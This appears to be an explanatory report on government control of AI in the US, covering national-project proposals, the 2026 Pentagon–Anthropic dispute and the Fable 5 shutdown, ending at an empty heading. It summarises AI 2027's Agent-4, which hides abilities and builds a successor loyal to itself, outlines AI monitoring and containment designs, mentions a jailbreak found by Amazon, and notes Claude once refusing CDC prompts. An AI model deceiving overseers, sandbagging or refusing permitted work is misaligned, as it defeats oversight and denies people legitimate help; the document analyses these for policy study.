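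*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers still want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for AI. The original idea depended on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s it had turned out to be much more common than the panel believed. Controlling AI through advanced chips would run the same risk if chips became easier to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's supply. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

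Negotiations over AI would face almost the same dispute over who goes first. A leading state will want inspection before it gives anything up, and a state that is behind will see inspection as a way to lock in the leader's advantage. The dispute could be harder to settle with AI. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more of them add little, so the Soviet Union could eventually feel secure without matching every American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, so a state that fell behind during a staged agreement might never feel safe enough to finish it.

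## Proposals for a single national AI project

In 2024 and 2025, several writers and a congressional commission described how the US government might take charge of AI. They disagreed about how closely it would follow the example of the atomic weapons industry, which Roosevelt's government built and owned. A 2026 essay, written after the first serious clashes between the government and an AI company, describes a slower route to government control in which the companies stay private.

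### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) made the best-known forecast. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of AGI project, which he called "The Project". He presented this mainly as a prediction, though he also thought a private company shouldn't be in charge of superintelligence.

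He expected scientists, executives and officials to accept the idea slowly as AI improved, until a frightening event convinced them. An AI system might help a novice make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems by itself, or investigators might find Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027. He compared the shift to the response to the Covid pandemic. In early 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

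He pictured a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, probably through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the army would need to employ the researchers. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By 2028 or 2029 their systems would be rapidly automating AI research, and superintelligence would exist by 2030. The government would keep the military uses. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would develop civilian products, as Boeing developed the 707 airliner after its bombers.

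Aschenbrenner expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028 and the explosive phase to be under way by 2028 or 2029, so the government could be two years early or barely on time. Covid is also an optimistic comparison, because a government can close businesses and send out money by order, while merging rival laboratories and building a secure data centre is closer to what Groves had to do. If Washington again needed 37 months, starting from a fright in early 2027, it would have control in early 2030, about when Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence. He did expect officials to be late and clumsy, and recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money and that the American uranium committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941.

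He also thought ordinary regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly. His forecast therefore supports only half of the argument that gradual progress brings governments in first. In his forecast, visible progress gets the government's attention, but the government has to run a project because the decisive stretch lasts about a year, which is too short for standards and licences to keep up.

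### The Commission's call for a race

Five months later, the idea reached Congress through the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises lawmakers on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every kind of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most writers would call the second part superintelligence.

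The programme would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the rules that let defence orders go ahead of a supplier's other orders. The recommendation sets no date, and its only trigger is competition with China. It does not specify who would own the resulting systems or decide whether to release them. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that the panel offered no specific funding plan.

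The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading. DuPont gave up its patents and profit, and the government owned the plants. The Commission's plan would give companies money and priority access to chips, while the state would get only the control that officials wrote into the contracts. Such a programme could make a company much more powerful without making it any easier to govern.

The case for racing was also weaker than the recommendation suggests. The USCC found that China was advancing quickly but with mixed success, and that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Its stronger argument was that whichever country gained a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power. That is a reason to protect a lead, but not evidence that China was running a crash programme to build AGI.

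### A committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, follows a leading American AI company through the takeoff. They tried to predict events accurately, but described the scenario as only one of many possible futures and wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes, describes the government's role month by month. In August 2027 officials realise that AI systems are rapidly speeding up AI research. They tighten export controls, brief the closest intelligence allies and discuss nationalising the data centres of companies that have fallen behind. In September the leading company has a system called Agent-4, which pursues its own goals and hides some of its abilities. A leak to the *New York Times* in October causes a public backlash, and Congress issues subpoenas. Officials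 and executives then form an Oversight Committee, which votes on whether to pause. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and humanity eventually dies out.

A government would be moving very fast if it went from understanding the problem to forming a joint committee in two or three months. In the scenario, that is still too slow, because the dangerous system already exists when the committee first meets. The company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, so if the committee takes a month to vote, each copy can do 50 months of work.

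The committee's power to order a pause is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the company's staff, and on AI systems that may be deceiving them, to learn whether a pause is necessary. A government could win the formal right to decide and still decide badly because it lacked its own experts.

### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke wrote *Soft Nationalization* partly as a reply to Aschenbrenner. They thought the industry was too large to take over in one move. By their count it had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants in 2024, and the chip maker Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion. They also expected officials to worry that a takeover would remove the competition that had put the United States ahead.

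They listed thirteen kinds of lever, most of which range from mild to severe. Oversight could range from regular data reports to officials working permanently inside a laboratory, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power plants. In management, the government could ask for an advisory role or appoint the executives itself, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. For staff, the options range from security clearances to central allocation of researchers, which they said would involve conscription.

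Cheng and Katzke used three hypothetical cases to show how the levers might combine. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of researchers with enormous salaries, and the US government restricts where key researchers may travel and work. In 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and the US government puts its own people on company boards and requires the companies to do military work. In 2035, a biotechnology start-up finds that its AI can design viruses to attack particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company and bans private research of that kind. The dates are illustrative, but Cheng and Katzke thought the general process had already begun, and they expected it to leave most companies in private hands.

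One commenter objected that the obstacles to full nationalization would only hold if the government stayed fairly calm, and that officials frightened of superintelligence would find a way past the lawyers and shareholders. The reply was that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would use milder measures in the meantime. That is a good answer if takeoff is gradual, but in a fast takeoff officials would not have those years.

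Another commenter thought the term covered too much, since government contracts and some inspections are ordinary in many industries. Cheng and Katzke's side agreed that this was true of many of the individual levers. The concession weakens their forecast, because a model that counts every contract as a step towards nationalization can hardly be proven wrong.

The 2026 essay in The Cairo Review is easier to test because it arranges similar measures in stages. In the visibility stage, companies report on their models and computing clusters and let officials test them. In the conditional permission stage, the government has a say over large training runs, who may use the riskiest models, and whether companies may release their models' weights (trained parameters). In the operational integration stage, companies build classified systems, come to depend on defence contracts and give the government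 priority access to hardware. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fail or a crisis arrives.

The essay also identifies four events that could push Washington further along this path:

- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
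- The armed forces come to depend on private models and demand guaranteed access.
- China makes a breakthrough, or another foreign development seems to threaten the American lead.

As Herd expected, specialists inside government could notice all of these without an economic boom.

| Account | What sets it off | When | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A frightening demonstration or the discovery of spies | 2027–28 | One merged project under government direction |
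| USCC | Competition with China | No date | Private companies with long government contracts |
| *AI 2027* | Officials grasp the speed of AI research, then a leak | August–October 2027 | A joint committee of officials and executives |
| Cheng and Katzke | A series of security scares | Already under way in 2024 | Private ownership with growing state control |
| The Cairo Review | Any of the four events above | Pressure peaks in the late 2020s | Private companies that work like defence contractors |

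### How to build a project that is safe to run

A government that merged the laboratories would have to decide how to run them, and Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had studied the question. His own essay sketches a design. He would cut the main computing cluster off from outside networks and require several people to approve sensitive actions, so that neither an AI system nor a single employee could smuggle out the model weights. Weaker but more trusted AI systems would monitor the stronger ones, perhaps using just as much computing power. Developers would try to keep dangerous biology and chemistry out of the training data. For as long as possible, the military would use the strongest systems only for research in isolation, and would deploy their inventions rather than the systems themselves.

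Each of these measures takes time or computing power, so a project can use them only if it is well ahead. A six-month pause for safety tests would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but more than all of a two-month lead. He therefore thought that safety required a healthy lead over China. But a public race might also make China move faster, which would shrink the lead that the precautions depend on.

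Secrecy also limits oversight. Most of Congress, and even the vice president, knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid repeating this and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But each additional person with full knowledge of the project could leak its secrets, while keeping the group small leaves fewer people who might object to a bad order.

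Spying may also have started long before any merger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's study of how to secure a national effort, claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Outsiders cannot easily check this. If it is true, a quick merger would help China, because spies who now see one company's work might get access to everyone's. The government would have to vet the staff first, which would slow its response.

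Aschenbrenner wanted the project to include allies as well as American companies. He suggested Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and other democracies for their industry. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. He thought allies with a similar veto could help check American power. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, so an ally would want more than a leader's signed promise, perhaps some of the chips and data centres on its own soil.

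He proposed a looser offer for other countries. They would get peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with it, and in return they would give up their own superintelligence projects. He would make this offer to China once the United States was clearly going to win. Baruch's negotiators argued over who should go first, and this plan avoids that argument only by waiting until the rival has nothing left to bargain with. A rival that saw this coming would have good reason to sabotage the project early, a danger he acknowledged.

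### Objections to a takeover

The Cairo Review lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution among the legal issues that direct government seizure of an AI company would raise. Courts could not settle these quickly. The companies' models are also tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, so officials could not easily separate Google's laboratory from the rest of the company. A joint venture through defence contracts avoids many of these problems because the owners agree to it. But it also gives the owners time to bargain, and a government in a hurry may not be able to wait.

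Staff are a harder problem, because the government could acquire a company's models and still lose the people who improve them. Aschenbrenner expected the core researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Some would refuse, and others would fail the vetting. In 1945 the government could not persuade DuPont to stay at Hanford, and researchers with savings and other job offers would be even harder to keep. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that AI systems will soon do most of the research. If so, the staffing problem is worst at the start, when the government is setting up the project.

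Another objection is that one project would be slower and more careless than several competing ones. Cheng and Katzke pointed out that a merger would remove rival approaches as well as rival firms. The reply is that competition also makes safety harder, because a company that pauses for three months falls behind the others, while a merged project could pause without worrying about a domestic rival. This seems right, but the merged project would still face competition from China, and it would have no domestic competitor to point out its safety mistakes.

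The most serious objection to a national project concerns the power it would give the state. Aschenbrenner worried more that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He trusted the state more because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for more than two centuries. He noted that the armed forces could already seize power, and that Americans don't guard against this by giving companies nuclear weapons.

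But one of his footnotes undermines this answer. He wrote that a company head would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, so officers could no longer block an illegal order by refusing to carry it out. A government project would therefore need new checks, such as AI systems that refuse illegal orders and a requirement that several people from different branches approve their use.

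Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 report that lists concentrated power, whether in companies or states, among the dangers of rapid AI progress. The report calls for an international deal to spread the transition to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. On that view, a national project meant to race would solve the problem of private control but make the other dangers worse.

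### The forecasts against events

As of early October 2026, the United States had no single national AI project. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened export controls. In September the leading companies each signed the voluntary White House accord separately.

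Aschenbrenner gave himself until 2028, so this isn't yet a failure. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a March review for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, is weaker evidence, and a reader's tally beneath it lists The Project as still open. Several readers saw little sign of the race with China he had expected, which is a problem for his trigger. One noted that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips to help its own chip maker, Huawei. A government that believed it was months from AGI would probably have bought the Nvidia chips.

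The same difficulty applies to the USCC, which based its case entirely on competition with China. Its programme needed an act of Congress and a large budget. Congress has not made a large appropriation, which suggests that lawmakers did not share the USCC's sense of urgency.

In *AI 2027*, the US government panics in August 2027, when it realizes that an intelligence explosion is under way. That date is still ten months away, so the prediction can't be checked yet. But the government has already intervened earlier than the scenario suggests. In June 2026, officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, a released model, because of a reported way around its safeguards, not because they had concluded that an intelligence explosion was under way.

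Cheng and Katzke's account fits events best, but it was also the easiest to satisfy. The staged path is a stricter test. According to The Cairo Review, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected licences for advanced models and set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Several executives reportedly believe that officials now expect this access whether or not the law requires it. These events match the visibility stage, with some informal permission as well.

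The stages have not happened in order, however. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified systems before the Pentagon dispute, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. AI was thus well integrated into government operations while the government still had no settled procedure for stopping a dangerous release. Military customers can get what they want through contracts with individual companies, but a general power to block releases needs a legal basis and agreement among several agencies. The state may therefore come to depend on these companies before it can reliably restrain them.

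## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use

The Pentagon already depended on Anthropic's Claude models when the two began to disagree over how it could use them. In early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and every military contractor, and two federal courts have disagreed about how much of this the law allowed.

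### Claude in classified work

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts this history, most of it undisputed. Security officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won contracts then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

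Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, so it had to trust the department to keep to the contract.

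### The demand and the two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

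Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his objections to surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be vital, but he considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own. Better models would weaken this objection but strengthen the one to surveillance.

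Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two bans would have restricted it little in practice. Officials objected to a company setting the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

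Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and military partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

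Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The threats are logically compatible, since a military can need a tool and distrust its maker. But Hegseth had said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe, which suggests that he cared more about getting the concession than about any danger from Claude.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that already relied on it six months to stop. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even outside defence.

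### What the law let the government do

**Procurement power** is a buyer's ordinary freedom to choose its suppliers and propose terms. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could replace his company and offered to help with the transition. When Lin (2026) suspended the government's measures in March, she stressed that the Pentagon could still move to other AI providers. But a buyer can get only what someone is willing to sell, and ending its contract with a supplier does not remove that supplier's product from the systems of the buyer's other contractors.

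**Designation as a supply-chain risk** affects those contractors. Congress created the power in 2010 because it was concerned that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The power lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems after finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a parallel power. Hegseth used both on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a war. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

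The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in his 2023 executive order on AI to require companies to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. The Commerce Department had begun turning these requirements into regular rules when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

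Hegseth's threat went much further than a duty to report. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier can usually reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, although the Commerce Department can override this. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without the limits was a product it did not sell. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract, since Anthropic enforced the two military limits only through its terms. That answer would not cover an order to retrain Claude, which would require Anthropic's staff to build something new. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

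### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review the designation under the 2018 law. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the other measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed what it called "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

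| | 2010 power (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 power (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

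Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a fair hearing. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that neither the 2010 law nor the facts supported a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

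The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covered only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears next to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she thought, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms it disliked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that even a software firm able to cut off a customer who stops paying might now qualify as a supply chain risk.

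The two courts relied on different facts about Claude. Lin emphasised that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two military limits, while Katsas emphasised that Anthropic, by its own account, builds some restrictions into its models. Both points can be true, because a contract can ban surveillance while training makes a model refuse other requests. In 2025, for example, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The incident shows that a vendor's choices can hinder a government without ill will, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude Gov, whose new versions the Pentagon tests before using them.

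Lin and the D.C. Circuit also drew opposite conclusions from the continuing negotiations. Lin thought nobody would keep negotiating with a suspected saboteur. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that officials determined to punish Anthropic for its speech would not have kept seeking a deal after years of its public advocacy. According to Scientific American, a senior official told Axios in February that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". The remark supports Lin's view that officials meant to punish the company, but it does not settle the First Amendment question, because "forcing our hand" could refer to the refusal as easily as to the publicity.

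### Who should set the limits

Suppose a military intelligence unit buys the location records of two million American phones and asks Claude to identify everyone who attended a protest. The unit's lawyers consider this lawful, but Anthropic considers it mass surveillance. Anthropic's terms would require the unit to stop or ask for an exception, while the Pentagon's terms would let the Pentagon's own lawyers decide.

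The government's argument is strongest in such a borderline case. Voters can remove a president and courts can review officials' actions, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he objects to a vendor joining critical missions while keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders cannot be sure the tool will be available when they need it.

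The vendor's case is that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law has not caught up with the technology, that makers know best where their products fail, and that a seller has no duty to sell. In October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

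The Pentagon could reasonably insist on suppliers who accept its terms. Because contractors had built Claude into their own products, the Pentagon also had some reason to drop Claude entirely instead of slowly reviewing every system. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings is much harder to defend, since a contractor using Claude for an unrelated civilian customer poses no obvious risk to a weapon. Neither side's terms solve the surveillance problem that Amodei described. Congress could solve it by restricting what agencies may buy and analyse, and those limits would apply whichever vendor an agency used.

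### What rival developers did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater". In July, OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these limits are close to the ones that Hegseth had refused to accept from Anthropic. OpenAI added that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, which may be why officials found its terms easier to accept. It is hard to judge from a public summary whether OpenAI's limits would stop a use that Pentagon lawyers had approved.

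Some employees at Google and OpenAI sympathized with Anthropic, but their employers kept their government work. On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked the company's chief scientist for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models. Staff from OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Competition between the companies let the Pentagon replace Anthropic, which had been the first supplier in its classified networks.

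### What the government gained

By September the Pentagon was preparing to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. As of late November the designation under the 2018 law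 remained in force.

Hegseth punished Anthropic with a formal designation seven days after his ultimatum, but moving its classified work to other vendors took about seven months. Lin suspended the wider ban less than a month after Trump announced it. A government trying to take over a dangerous system would face the same delays, because an order on social media does not give officials a working replacement or a secure legal basis.

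The dispute began over a contract, not an alarming leap in AI or the discovery of spies. Officials had learned Claude's military value by using it, much as Herd expected national security staff to do. People who argue that gradual progress brings governments in first often expect the state to stop companies from doing something dangerous, but here the state wanted fewer limits than the company did. Forecasting that governments will control AI is therefore little help in predicting how cautiously they will use it.

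The Pentagon also did not gain a veto over Anthropic's releases, or command or ownership of the company. It could exclude Claude from military work, which cost Anthropic business but did not affect its other customers. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November. The next day, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

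Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the company had released only to selected users. The Pentagon could exclude Claude because OpenAI and others could supply a substitute. If one company had the only model able to do an essential job, the Pentagon would lose more than the company by banning the model, and officials would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it.

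## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, during its court fight with the Pentagon, but did not release it to the public. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with much stronger safeguards, to customers worldwide. Three days later, a US government order took Fable 5 offline.

### A model for selected users

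Mythos could find flaws in software that experts had missed for decades, and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, that it was not selling Mythos generally because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that run or protect important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic hoped to sell models of this strength eventually, once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous answers. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought it was reasonable to delay the release to give trusted teams extra time.

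The National Security Agency (NSA) was also using Mythos by mid-April, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was telling courts at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a later Financial Times report that the agency was using the model for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there to adapt it. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. These reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are plausible because no other company sold anything comparable to Mythos in April.

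Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named a firm, which denied any such link, and a source close to Anthropic said the company cut off access soon after officials asked. By then, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls, which are legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

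### The voluntary review that Trump signed on 2 June

During this argument, the White House was deciding how much say it wanted over new models. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, as a comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) shows.

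The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the review as follows.

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building a model.
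3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. Officials and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a company handed a model to officials on 1 September and then gave its partners a month with it, the public release would come around the end of October.

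A company could skip every step without breaking a rule, so this was not a licensing system. Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences, which Trump's officials used ten days later.

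Agencies also had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, so the deadline was still more than seven weeks away when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Officials nevertheless complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, and Anthropic claimed to have had explicit approval. If so, officials had the early access that the order was meant to secure and allowed the release.

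### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The timeline below uses US Eastern Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Fable 5 |
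| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Jassy then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They sent him to Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's most advanced models.

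Amazon's motives are hard to establish. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and a shutdown would damage that investment. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that one source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and that Amazon would not discuss the conversation. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

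### Why a rule about nationality shut everyone out

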